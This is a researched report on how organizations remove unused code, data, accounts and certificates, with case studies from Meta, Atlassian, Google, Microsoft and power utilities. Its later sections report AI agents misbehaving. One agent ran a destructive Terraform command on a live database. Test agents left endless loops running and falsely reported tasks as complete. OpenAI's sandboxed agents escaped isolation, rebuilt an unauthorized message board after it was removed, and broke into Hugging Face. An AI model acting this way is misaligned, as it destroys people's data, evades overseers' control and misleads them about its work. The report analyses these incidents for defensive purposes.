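Meta reports that in one year SCARF removed 12.8 million types of data from 21 storage systems. Approving each one by hand, at one minute each, would have kept about 120 people busy full time, which helps explain why SCARF doesn't wait for replies. The total for code is less certain. Meta's posts give more than 100 million lines over five years, in over 370,000 changes, while the abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) gives 104 million lines "in the last year alone". The five-year figure is more likely to be right, because two of the posts give it and one describes how the total built up.

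None of these accounts gives an error rate. Meta admits that SCARF has deleted code that was in use, and that some of these deletions reached its live products before other checks caught them. For data, even an error rate of one in a million would have meant about 13 wrong deletions that year.

Meta lets SCARF delete code in some programming languages without human review. Google's comparable program, Sensenmann, sends its proposed deletions to people for review. It proposes more than 1,000 a week and has deleted nearly 5% of Google's C++ code, according to Norman (2023). Engineers can usually restore deleted code easily because the software that stores it keeps old versions, but they can't recover deleted data unless someone has a copy.

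Meta and Google can also search most of the code that might use whatever they want to delete. A company whose customers have written its web address into their own programs can't search those programs, so it has to rely more on blocking access and waiting.

### Atlassian deletes customers' sites instead of an app

These checks help establish whether anyone needs an item, but the deletion command may still target a different one. On April 5, 2022, the software company Atlassian set out to remove an old app that it had already built into another product. Customers no longer needed the app, but Atlassian deleted 883 customer sites instead, with all the products on them.

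According to Atlassian's own review (2022), one team asked another to delete the app but mistakenly supplied the IDs of the sites where it was installed instead of the ID of each copy of the app. The deletion software accepted either kind of ID and deleted whatever the ID referred to, without a warning.

Atlassian had taken three sensible precautions, but none caught the error. Colleagues reviewed how the script called the deletion software but didn't check the numbers. Engineers tried the script in a test system, where the customers' numbers did not exist. They then ran it successfully on 30 real sites, using numbers that someone had collected before the misunderstanding. For a small trial to catch errors in the list of items to delete, as well as in the script, the trial items have to come from that list.

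Atlassian's script ran for 23 minutes and deleted a site about every second and a half. The first customer complained after eight minutes, when roughly 300 sites would have been gone if the pace was steady. Stopping the script then would have saved most of the others. But Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm, because the deletions went through a standard process. Staff did not connect the complaint with the script until 52 minutes after it had finished. To avoid overloading its databases, Netflix's newer system starts bulk deletions slowly and then speeds up. A slow start would also have limited the damage at Atlassian.

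The script could either mark items for deletion, which would have left them recoverable, or delete them permanently. Someone chose the wrong mode, according to Atlassian's technology chief (quoted in TechRadar, 2022).

Atlassian had backups, but it had only practised restoring one site or a few at a time. Its first method needed about 70 steps and 48 hours for each batch, and would have taken three weeks to restore everyone. A second method reused the sites' old identification numbers and cut the time per batch to about 12 hours. The last customers got their sites back after 14 days. Atlassian says that no customer permanently lost more than the last five minutes of data. The restoration occupied hundreds of staff and took far more work than restoring a single site would have suggested.

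The deletion also made it harder for customers to complain, because the support form required a valid site address and their sites were gone. Atlassian could not easily contact them either, because it had deleted the site administrators' details and many of its other contacts were out of date.

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. It promised to make every future deletion recoverable for a period and to test each new kind of deletion on its own sites first. In a progress report that November, Atlassian said it had reduced the number of services that could delete anything and was preparing a mandatory delay before deleting a site.

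### An end date that nobody chose for UniSuper

Google Cloud deleted infrastructure belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with about 615,000 members, although nobody had given a command to delete anything. Members could not log in to their accounts from April 29 to May 15, 2024, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*.

In early 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud (a group of machines reserved for one customer) for UniSuper, and left one setting blank. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) says that the tool therefore gave the private cloud a one-year term, with automatic deletion at the end. Nobody knew at the time that it would do this. Google normally notifies a customer before a deletion the customer has requested, but UniSuper hadn't requested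 this one, so it received no notice.

Early reports overstated the deletion. The Pragmatic Engineer wrote that Google had deleted UniSuper's subscription and all the data in it. Google's later review says the deletion affected only one of UniSuper's several private clouds, and that UniSuper's account and its backups in Google's separate storage service survived. Google has an interest in making the deletion seem smaller, but UniSuper (2024) also refers readers to that review.

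Those backups, together with backup software from another company, helped UniSuper and Google rebuild the system. The backups were in the same region as the private cloud but survived because they belonged to a different service, which the end date didn't cover.

An end date can be a good way to remove things nobody remembers, but it needs a warning and a period when the item is switched off but can still be restored. UniSuper got neither, and Google has since retired the internal tool and checked all its other private clouds of this type for the same fault.

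### An AI agent cleans up duplicates

In February 2026, engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live database while an AI agent was cleaning up for him. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores from an online course platform. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to put a second website on Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description and records what it has created in a "state file". Claude had recommended keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but Grigorev put both in one setup to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month.

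Grigorev had just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing system and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped Terraform, but it had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.

While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one. It then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one by one. Terraform had created the duplicates, so this seemed reasonable to Grigorev, and he let the agent continue. But the old file described the live course platform, so the command destroyed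 the platform, including its database, network and automatic backups.

Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the missing file did not itself cause the deletion. The live system was in danger only after the old file was restored and the agent ran a command that deleted everything listed in it. As at Atlassian, the decision about what to remove was sound, but the command targeted something else.

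Several ordinary precautions would have prevented the loss. The command ran with automatic approval, so it deleted the resources without waiting for Grigorev to confirm the list. Deletion protection for the database wasn't switched on in either Terraform or Amazon. Unlike UniSuper's backups, these depended on the same setup as the database and disappeared with it.

Grigorev was lucky that Amazon's support staff found a backup he could not see in his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in it held 1,943,200 rows. He had upgraded his support plan that night to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

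He blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. The agent may now propose changes, but he reads each plan and runs the commands himself. He has turned on deletion protection in both places and keeps extra backups outside Terraform's control. Every night a program also restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query to check that the data is readable.

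## What has made removal rates improve

Switching things off before deleting them makes a cleanup safer but doesn't prompt anyone to start one. Organizations have tried four ways to get more cleanup done: measuring what is left over, setting deadlines backed by fines, purging everything unused in one large effort, and giving access an end date. The quality of the evidence for these methods varies widely.

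### Showing owners the figures

The clearest recorded improvements came after someone measured the problem. The share of comatose servers at four data centres fell from 34% to 8% in the year after their managers saw the figures. The IRS removed 23 former employees from its personal-device program the day after auditors raised the issue.

Figures don't always have this effect. The Department of Homeland Security had been warned about its identity cards in three earlier audits, and it still revoked about half of leavers' cards late or possibly never. The difference may be whether the information owners received showed them what to remove. The data centre managers had software that tracked each machine, and the IRS had only 23 people to deal with, whereas a department that learns its process is weak still has to find the cards.

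It is harder to establish whether such gains last. The server study followed its facilities for only a year. The IRS has a longer record because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checks its controls every year. GAO's *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026) covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, during which more than 25,000 people left the IRS and its workforce shrank by about a quarter.

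The IRS began that audit with 30 open recommendations and completed 14 of them. It did best on computer configuration, where open recommendations fell from 12 to 5 and GAO added none. In account management, the IRS closed one of four and GAO added three, leaving six. The IRS had not promptly removed network access from people on paid leave, and had not consistently removed their permissions in another system. It also had no effective process for reconfirming that users of six systems, several of them financial, still needed access.

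Six open recommendations aren't necessarily worse than four, because a recommendation can concern one account or thousands. GAO also attributes the new problems partly to workforce upheaval, so they aren't evidence that earlier fixes stopped working. The yearly audits evidently got many known faults fixed, but those fixes did not cover thousands of people leaving in an unfamiliar way.

### A 24-hour deadline with fines

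Unlike a federal agency, a North American power company can be fined for removing access late. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for companies that run the grid. Under CIP-004, the standard that covers staff training, background checks and access, a company must remove certain access within 24 hours after someone's employment ends, for example the person's ability to enter a secured area without an escort.

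The deadline for removing access to sensitive information about the company's systems is slightly later, at the end of the next calendar day, according to *Access Management for BES Cyber System Information*, a presentation by the regional regulator Texas RE. At least every 15 months, the company must also check that everyone with this access still needs it for their current job. That check can catch people who changed jobs within the company, who aren't covered by a deadline tied to an employee's last day.

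Stradford and Miller (2026), who advise power companies on compliance, say that missing the 24-hour deadline for removal is a common violation of CIP-004. They blame poor coordination between the personnel, IT and compliance departments. WECC, the regulator for the western grid, lists CIP-004 among the most-reported standards in its *Oversight Trends Update* (2026). Across all regions, five of NERC's cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). CIP-004 is probably one of the five, but even a separate total for it wouldn't show how many removals were late, because it would include missed training and late background checks.

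These reports count violations but not departures, so they don't give a miss rate to compare with the federal figures. In raw totals, Homeland Security revoked about 17,000 identity cards a year late or possibly never, roughly 20 times the 800 violations that power companies accumulated under five entire standards. But one violation can cover several people, and far fewer people may have the kind of access that CIP-004 protects. The count also depends partly on companies noticing and reporting their own failures.

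Independent audits are somewhat reassuring. FERC (2025), the federal energy regulator, has checked companies against the cybersecurity standards every year since fiscal 2016. Its latest audits found that most companies' processes met the requirements, though some possible violations remained, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*. These results are better than those of the Homeland Security audits, but they cover all the cybersecurity standards together, so they don't show whether fines speed up the removal of access.

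White & Case, a law firm that summarizes enforcement cases, reports a 2011 settlement with a penalty of $180,000 for four violations, an average of $45,000 each. One person could still enter a secured area after he no longer needed to, though he never tried. The settlement is 15 years old, so it's a weak guide to current fines. It also doesn't name the companies, which spared them bad publicity.

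How regulators set that penalty may matter more than the amount. White & Case notes that they counted self-reporting in the companies' favour and repeated violations against them. Such a system gives companies a reason to search for their own late removals. At Homeland Security, the inspector general searched for them instead.

More reports can therefore be a good sign. Companies in the western region self-reported 50% more cybersecurity violations than four years earlier. WECC found notable increases in violations involving security updates and physical security, but it also lists the strength of companies' internal checks as a factor in how many violations they report.

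A fine can't help when the company doesn't know that someone has left. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* describes a power company that reported two failures to remove a contractor's physical access within 24 hours, under an earlier version of CIP-004. In the first, the contractor's employer had not notified the power company within four hours of the termination. The power company was still held responsible for the violation. WECC still finds weak oversight of outside firms at many companies, though this finding concerns less critical systems.

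ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter March 2026* (2026), from a regional grid regulator, announced an automatic review of inactive accounts on the regulators' own compliance system every two weeks, starting in the second quarter of 2026.

### Microsoft's purge

Microsoft did a much larger cleanup after what Dark Reading's *Microsoft Trims Cloud Cyberattack Surface in Security Push* calls "a couple of major intrusions" into its network. These presumably included the Midnight Blizzard attack. The company looked for unused applications and inactive tenants. A tenant is a separate area in Microsoft's cloud with its own users, applications and settings. An organization or an engineer can create one for live work or for testing.

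Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) reported the first totals in September 2024, after the company had gone once through all the applications in the tenants it uses for live services and office work. *Securing our future* (2025) and Microsoft's later progress reports added to those totals.

| Progress report | Inactive tenants removed | Unused applications removed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 5.75 million | 730,000 |
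| April 2025 | 550,000 more | Not given |
| November 2025 | 560,000 more | 83,000 more |
| July 2026 | Not given | 1.4 million, period not stated |

The first row shows how much can pile up at a company with plenty of money and security experts. The later rows show that one pass wasn't enough. Microsoft removed another 670,000 applications after its first complete pass if the 1.4 million in *Securing our future* (2026) is a running total, and even more if that figure covers only a recent period.

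After the first purge, Microsoft removed tenants at a steady pace of about 80,000 a month in both periods. Perhaps that is how fast tenants fall out of use, in which case the original 5.75 million would have taken about six years to build up (5,750,000 / 80,000 = 72 months). Or Microsoft may have been finding old tenants that it missed the first time, or widening its definition of "unused". By then, according to Computer Weekly, it had also set strict limits on the lifetime of new test tenants, which should have slowed the build-up of unused ones.

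Calculating a miss rate from any of these totals would require the number of tenants Microsoft kept. The totals also don't show how many removals were mistakes, so they are poor evidence that other companies could safely purge on this scale.

By April 2025, Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months into the whole security program. The purge served only a few of the program's 28 objectives, but most organizations couldn't match even a small fraction of that total effort.

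Microsoft also changed the incentives, which usually favour keeping things. Every employee now has a security goal that is part of their performance review, so neglect can count against them. The company also began recording new things as people create them, so that nobody has to search for them years later. According to Microsoft, one tool adds about 80% of its code repositories and automated build processes to the inventory at creation, and another finds the rest within 24 hours.

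Microsoft concedes in *Operationalizing security* that cleaning up unused tenants is difficult and that keeping such risks from returning unnoticed is harder. In July 2026, the company wrote that its security foundations last only when "continuously validated, not periodically audited". Because Microsoft has an interest in advertising its progress, these admissions are more believable than the totals.

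### Why web certificates now expire sooner

A website's certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to the site's address. It can become wrong before it expires, for example if the owner sells the address or someone steals the key. Until 2026, a new certificate could last 398 days, so the seller of an address might be able to impersonate the buyer for more than a year.

Revocation is supposed to prevent this. The certificate authority that issued the certificate cancels it, in some cases within 24 hours. Every visitor's browser then has to check for the cancellation, either in a list of cancelled certificates or by asking the authority's server about the certificate it has received. A page that loads pictures and scripts from a dozen addresses may need a dozen such checks. If an answer is slow, the browser can make the visitor wait, or it can stop checking and open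 the page anyway, in which case the revocation doesn't protect the visitor.

*Ballot SC081v3* (2025), from the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, calls relying on revocation alone "untenable". The number of certificates keeps growing, and revocation checks can overwhelm the servers that answer them. Revocation also needs several parties to act, and certificate authorities sometimes miss the deadline even when everyone knows which certificates are bad.

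An end date avoids most of this. It is part of the certificate, and the browser checks it against the clock on the visitor's device, so nobody has to notice that a certificate has become wrong or report it.

The maximum certificate life had been falling for years. The forum's first rules allowed 60 months, and it later cut this to 39. In 2020, when the authorities refused to accept shorter lives voluntarily, Apple imposed the 398-day limit through its own products (Ristić, 2025, *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days*). Google then campaigned for 90 days, but Apple proposed 47, and the forum adopted Apple's proposal in April 2025. Of the 30 authorities that voted, 25 were in favour and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favour.

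*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the schedule in the first two columns below. The third column assumes a certificate becomes wrong at a random point in its life, and the fourth assumes the owner renews it only when it expires.

| Issued from | Maximum life | Average time left when it becomes wrong | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 0.9 |
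| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 1.8 |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 3.7 |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days | 7.8 |

Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates* explains that the limits apply only to certificates issued on or after each date. A certificate issued for 398 days on March 14, 2026, will therefore work until April 2027.

The ballot also shortens how long an authority can reuse old proof that a customer controls a web address, from 398 days to 10 by March 2029. The authority will then have to check again at nearly every renewal, so someone who has sold an address won't be able to renew its certificate using last year's proof.

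Few organizations can manage that by hand for many certificates. The rules make automation a practical necessity without formally requiring it, and the forum welcomes this as a side benefit. The usual method is a protocol called ACME, in which a program on the web server requests a new certificate, proves that it controls the address, for example by publishing a code there, and installs the result. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* page urges staff who still renew by hand to switch to ACME.

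#### When renewal fails, and when it shouldn't succeed

Shorter certificate lifetimes mean more renewals, and so more chances for one to fail. Akamai, which sells services in this area, says the workload will grow ninefold and warns that companies tracking renewals in spreadsheets will have outages. Suppose a company has 500 certificates and staff forget 1% of renewals. That would cause about five outages a year with 398-day certificates and about 39 with 47-day certificates.

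Automation should reduce that 1%, but it doesn't help with a server missing from the inventory, which will fail within 47 days instead of running unnoticed for a year. As with a scream test, people will notice the failure only if they need the server at the time. An end date is also dangerous if nobody knows about it, as UniSuper found when its private cloud reached the end of a term it had never chosen.

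Automation that works perfectly creates a different problem, because it can keep renewing certificates for websites nobody wants. If Ruth's idle machine once hosted a test website and renews its own certificate, it can continue for as long as it runs and the web address points to it. Each renewal proves only that the machine controls the address. A stranger who takes over an abandoned address can pass the same check, so shorter certificate lifetimes give little protection against hijackers who exploit leftover directory entries.

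### How the four remedies compare

The remedies affect a backlog differently, as the illustrative figures below show. If 1,000 accounts, keys and machines become due for removal every month and the normal process misses 15% of them, about the rate in the two Homeland Security audits, the backlog grows by 150 a month.

| Remedy | Backlog after five years | Evidence for the remedy | Main weakness |
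|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | | |
| Measurement that halves the miss rate | 4,500 | Large gains over a year at a few facilities | Misses new kinds of departure |
| Fines that halve the miss rate | 4,500 | Counts of violations, but not of departures | Needs someone to report the departure |
| One complete purge after three years | 3,600 | Millions of removals at one company | The backlog starts growing again at once |
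| Expiry after 90 days, with no renewals | At most 450 | Sound mechanism, but the last cut for certificates comes in 2029 | Stops useful things too |
| Expiry after 90 days, with one orphan in ten renewing itself | About 1,300 | As above | Orphans that renew themselves never leave |

The purge looks better than halving the miss rate only because it was recent. Without another purge, the backlog would pass 4,500 after six more months and keep growing at the original rate. A purge makes most sense as a first step, followed by a change that reduces the number of new leftovers.

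Expiry works best because it limits how long an orphan can last, even if the miss rate never improves. But something has to enforce the date every time. Browsers do this for certificates, and a cloud provider can do it for a key or a rented machine. Copied files and lines in a cron table have no such enforcement unless someone builds it.

How well expiry works also depends on how renewal works. In the last row, 900 of the roughly 1,300 leftovers are orphans that were renewed automatically, and their number would grow by 180 a year. Requiring a current employee to confirm each renewal would prevent this, much as the 15-month check in CIP-004 is meant to do for people's access. But confirmation takes work, and busy managers may approve whatever is on the list. GAO found no effective process for such confirmations in six IRS systems, even though it audits the agency every year.

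## What AI agents have left behind so far

An expiry date or a yearly review helps only with accounts that somebody can identify. Accounts used by AI agents are harder to identify because many agents log in with a person's account or one that other programs also use.

### Whose account the agent uses

Suppose Ruth, in her last month, asks an AI agent to set up a second report for the marketing team. The agent could work inside her session, for example in a browser where she has already logged in. The company's systems would then treat everything it did as Ruth's work. The agent would lose its access when her session ended, and closing her account would keep it out permanently.

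An administrator could instead give the agent its own key, account or cloud role (a set of permissions that a program can take on for a limited time). As with any service account, this access can outlast Ruth's session and her job, so someone has to retire the agent separately.

In both cases, whatever the agent created stays behind. A job it scheduled still runs the next night, and a machine it rented appears on the next bill. If it published a code package, other people may already have built it into their own software.

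Temporary access can also produce permanent access. If the agent in Ruth's session creates a service account and saves a key for it, the key still works after the session ends. An administrator who checks only the agent's own access would find nothing and might conclude there was nothing to clean up.

In a January 2026 survey, Baron (2026), a researcher at the Cloud Security Alliance, asked 228 IT and security professionals how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action. Respondents could evidently choose several answers, since the shares, including the 12% who were unsure, add up to 174%.

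| The agent acts as | Respondents | How to end its access | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An application or workload identity (one that belongs to a running program) | 52% | Disable the identity | The program may do other work that also stops |
| A shared service account | 43% | Replace the account's credentials | Every other program that uses the account needs the new ones |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% | Disable the identity | Someone has to remember that it exists |
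| A human user | 31% | End the session and cancel any lasting permission | The logs show the person's name for the agent's actions |

An AI agent is easiest to clean up after when it has its own account. An administrator can disable that account without stopping anything else, and can search the logs for everything the agent created. If the agent shares an account, the same search returns the work of every program using that account, and somebody has to work out which machines belong to which program.

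Baron also asked how organizations cut off an agent. 49% said they disable its identity, 49% said they cancel its session tokens, and 42% said they shut down the machine or other environment it runs in. Shutting down the environment stops any background programs there, but a key the agent copied elsewhere still works. Disabling the identity blocks the agent's access but can leave its programs running. Neither removes a storage bucket or web address that the agent set up with another provider. The question was about stopping an agent quickly, so the answers don't show what organizations do when an agent has finished its work.

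### Two surveys paid for by sellers

The alliance ran another survey that month, with 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling AI agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, did the same for Baron's survey.

In the larger survey, 82% of enterprises had discovered previously unknown AI agents in their systems in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once, according to the text of the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement (2026). The headline result is that 82% "have" unknown agents, but respondents could hardly have reported agents they still didn't know about. A company that found one forgotten agent and removed it the same day would count towards the 82%.

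In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence in their ability to see which agents they have. The announcement treats this as a contradiction. Since 68% and 82% add up to 150%, at least half of all respondents had found unknown agents and were still confident. Some of them may be overconfident. Others may have found the agents because they search well, which would partly justify their confidence, since a company that never looks would find none.

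Fifty-one percent said such agents most commonly turn up in internal automation or scripting environments. Ruth's nightly job would be in the same kind of environment, and companies had trouble listing the jobs there long before anyone used AI agents.

Only 21% of the survey's respondents said that their organization had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Some organizations without one may still retire agents properly under their ordinary rules for service accounts. The survey also didn't measure whether the formal processes work, and a formal process can still miss accounts. Two Department of Homeland Security agencies, for example, missed roughly one in seven even though the department had written rules for departing staff.

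Baron's most quoted figure is a different 68%, which the report's summary describes as the share of organizations that "cannot clearly distinguish" between the actions of agents and of people. In the body of the report, 32% could distinguish them "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, which would include anyone who could tell them apart fairly well.

The result depends heavily on which answers Baron counted. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or to whoever started the agent, 25% strongly and 44% somewhat. If Baron had counted only the strongest answer here too, it could have reported that 75% can't confidently trace what an agent did. Counting the milder answers in both questions might have made both results seem reassuring.

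Also, 18% of respondents said their organization used no agents. If they answered the question about telling agents from humans, few of them can have chosen "very clearly", so the 68% would be too high for organizations that do use agents.

People chose to answer both surveys online, and those already worried about agents may have been more likely to do so. The margins of error, about 4 percentage points for the larger survey and 6 for Baron's, would apply only if the samples were random. The phrase "82% of enterprises" is also imprecise, because the respondents are individuals and two of them could work for the same company.

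The larger survey found that 65% had experienced an incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and that no respondent reported "zero material business impact". The second result is hard to believe, because if "incident" covers small mishaps, some should have done no harm worth mentioning. The answer choices may not have made that easy to report.

Sponsored surveys like these can show that a practice is common among the people who answered. Respondents are most reliable about events they saw, such as finding an agent nobody had told them about. They are less reliable about practices they may not follow closely. For example, a third of Baron's respondents didn't know how often their organization changes its agents' credentials. Neither survey counted agents or the accounts and machines they left behind, so neither provides a miss rate. The sponsors sell remedies for these problems, but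 the bias is more likely to come from which questions they asked and which answers they put in the headline than from false answers.

### Programs with no end

Direct observation is better evidence, but there is much less of it. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six AI agents on rented virtual machines for two weeks. The agents had email accounts, could chat with people and each other on Discord, and could run any command on their machines. Twenty researchers then tried to make them misbehave.

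One group of tests was meant to trap the agents in endless loops. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep checking its files for recent changes until there were none. Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped, leaving nothing behind. The researcher then asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that file for signs that it had gone out of date. Ash started two background programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced that the setup was complete. Both programs were loops with no stopping condition.

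The researcher asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash listed the problems, including that the programs would be "hard to manage/kill later". It left the two existing programs running, however, and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

In another test, the researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), or roughly 45,000 English words. This probably cost little, but Flux also created a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash, again with no end date. The conversation stopped only when the owner intervened.

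Two of the four tests therefore left programs or jobs that would run indefinitely. This doesn't show how often agents do so in general, because the researchers were trying to cause it and ran only four tests. The result is useful because the requests were ordinary. Nobody asked for a permanent program, and people ask assistants to "keep an eye on" things every day.

The leftovers also had no owner from the start, because the person who made the requests didn't control the machine and the machine's owner hadn't asked for anything. Ruth's jobs became orphaned only when she left the company, but an agent's leftovers can be orphaned just because the person who made the request loses interest.

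Agents can also leave scheduled work in places where administrators wouldn't think to look. OpenClaw, the software that ran these agents, has its own scheduler. By default, it also prompts the agent every 30 minutes to read and follow a checklist file, which the agent can edit. A line of plain English in that file could therefore make the agent repeat a task 48 times a day, and a search of the machine's cron tables would not find it.

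These schedulers often failed during the study, and the agents rarely used them to work on their own unless someone told them to. An agent's scheduled task may therefore look idle because it has never run, but it could still start working after a software update.

An agent can be told to clean up after itself, but somebody still has to check at the end that it has. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. One agent was supposed to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In a different conversation, the agent Ash deleted researchers' names from its memory files and said "the record is gone", but it could still read the names in the text of the current conversation.

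People also made mistakes under pressure. Before these tests, an owner saw two agents replying to each other without end, panicked and took one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

Some of the data agents leave behind keeps growing. Two other agents agreed to remember all their conversations with a researcher who was not their owner, and each kept a file on her that grew with each one. She also sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, after which the email server stopped working normally. The agents never told their owner about the growing burden on storage.

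### The message board that came back

A much larger case began at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In the summer of 2026 the company was training and testing new models in sandboxes that were supposed to keep the agents apart. But the agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal server, and on May 12 one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found ways to leave messages too, and the agents ended up using the server as an unauthorized message board.

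OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that communication between agents often began when one left a note or file in an outside system, usually as a memory aid for itself. Other agents noticed it and realized they could use the same place to share information. The leftover text itself changed what later agents did, whereas in most of the earlier cases in which a forgotten thing did harm, a person had to find it and decide to misuse it.

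OpenAI had several chances to deal with the board. An internal team saw an agent using it in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents using the board to move through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop.

By July 4 the agents had made so many requests that the server failed. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the message board. The leaders who handled the incident didn't know about the board or didn't grasp its importance, and let the tests resume.

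By July 8, agents had made a new message board, storing their messages in folder names. Someone reading the files on the server would have missed it.

Removing the board worked, but the cleanup failed because the agents that had built it were still running and still had a use for one. The same thing can happen on a small scale if an administrator deletes a scheduled job but not the background program that created it. The administrator has to stop whatever creates the leftovers before removing them.

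OpenAI's failure also resembles the late account closures at federal agencies, where a manager knew that someone had left but the people who could close the account did not. One of OpenAI's teams had known about the board for over a month, but word didn't reach the people who decided in July what had to be fixed.

### Cleaning up at Hugging Face

Some of the agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on July 19 and connected it with the intrusion a day later. By then Hugging Face had already published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes" run by an unknown AI model.

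The sandboxes were short-lived, but that did not shorten the cleanup, because the code that the agents had put on Hugging Face's machines stayed there after each sandbox and its contents disappeared. Until OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had no owner to ask what the agents had done or where.

Hugging Face's staff had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried AI models from commercial providers, but those refused because the material looked like a request for help with an attack. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on their own computers to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials that the agents had touched and separate real damage from distractions. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

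The log was a poor inventory in other ways. Hugging Face describes "tens of thousands" of automated actions, so the 17,000 events either combine several actions or leave some out. Rob T. Lee, who helped write an early post-mortem of the incident, reports for the security training institute SANS that the log was also full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like real malware.

That test code made the cleanup much bigger. The agents had scattered pieces of it around the network because their assigned task was a security exercise. It was harmless, but responders couldn't distinguish it from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, they rebuilt any system they were unsure about. They ended up rebuilding about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean images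 (stored copies of a machine's software known to be safe), which took longer than expected.

In its own disclosure, Hugging Face says only that it rebuilt the compromised machines, not how many. Lee and iTnews both give the figure of a third. Their accounts aren't independent, since both draw on the post-mortem, but Lee says the team that lived through the incident reviewed it. Neither account makes clear whether the figure means a third of the machines, of the clusters of machines or of something else.

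Responders had good reason to rebuild in doubtful cases, although an administrator with an unknown machine usually has good reason to keep it. Suppose that rebuilding a system costs 2,000 dollars and that leaving a rootkit on it would cost 500,000. Rebuilding then costs less on average whenever the chance of a rootkit is above 0.4% (2,000 / 500,000). Nobody under time pressure could be sure that the chance was lower than that for a suspicious file. Rebuilding a harmless system by mistake also does little damage, because a clean image returns it to working order.

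Rebuilding a machine from an image saves responders from having to decide what each file is, but it only works for things they can recreate. They can't recover a customer's data this way, and a stolen key still works after they rebuild the machine it came from. Hugging Face therefore cancelled and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. iTnews reports that the company replaced every credential, which avoids the kind of mistake Cloudflare made when it judged that four of its own were unused.

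The agents also left things outside Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI reports that some copied private test data into a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, and that one gained lasting access to an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Axios also mentions an account belonging to a user of another, unnamed service. Deleting every sandbox at OpenAI would not have removed any of this. OpenAI's response included quarantining the model mainly responsible.

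The incident is a bad guide to what an ordinary office agent leaves behind, because these agents had reduced safeguards and were working on a security test. Thousands of actions by an intruder also call for a harsher response than one spare machine does. But the extra work came largely from harmless files of unknown origin, and ordinary agents can leave many of those.

### An owner for every agent

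The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) advises security leaders to treat every agent as a "bounded, privileged insider identity", like a member of staff with powerful access within set limits. According to Lee, it also covers naming a human owner for each agent and authorizing people in advance to shut an agent down.

In June, the OpenAI staff who received the alert considered stopping the test but decided against it. There is no sign that they lacked permission, so authority to shut an agent down would not have been enough. A rule requiring them to stop in certain cases, such as when agents communicate without authorization, might have helped more.

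Several steps of a cleanup are easier when an agent has a named owner who knows when its task is over and whether the job it scheduled still matters. At present, responsibility is often vague. When asked who decides how agents log in and what they can reach, 28% of Baron's respondents named the security team, 21% the developers and 19% the IT department, while 9% said there was no clear owner. A team can set the rules for all agents, but it probably can't say whether a particular agent has finished its work.

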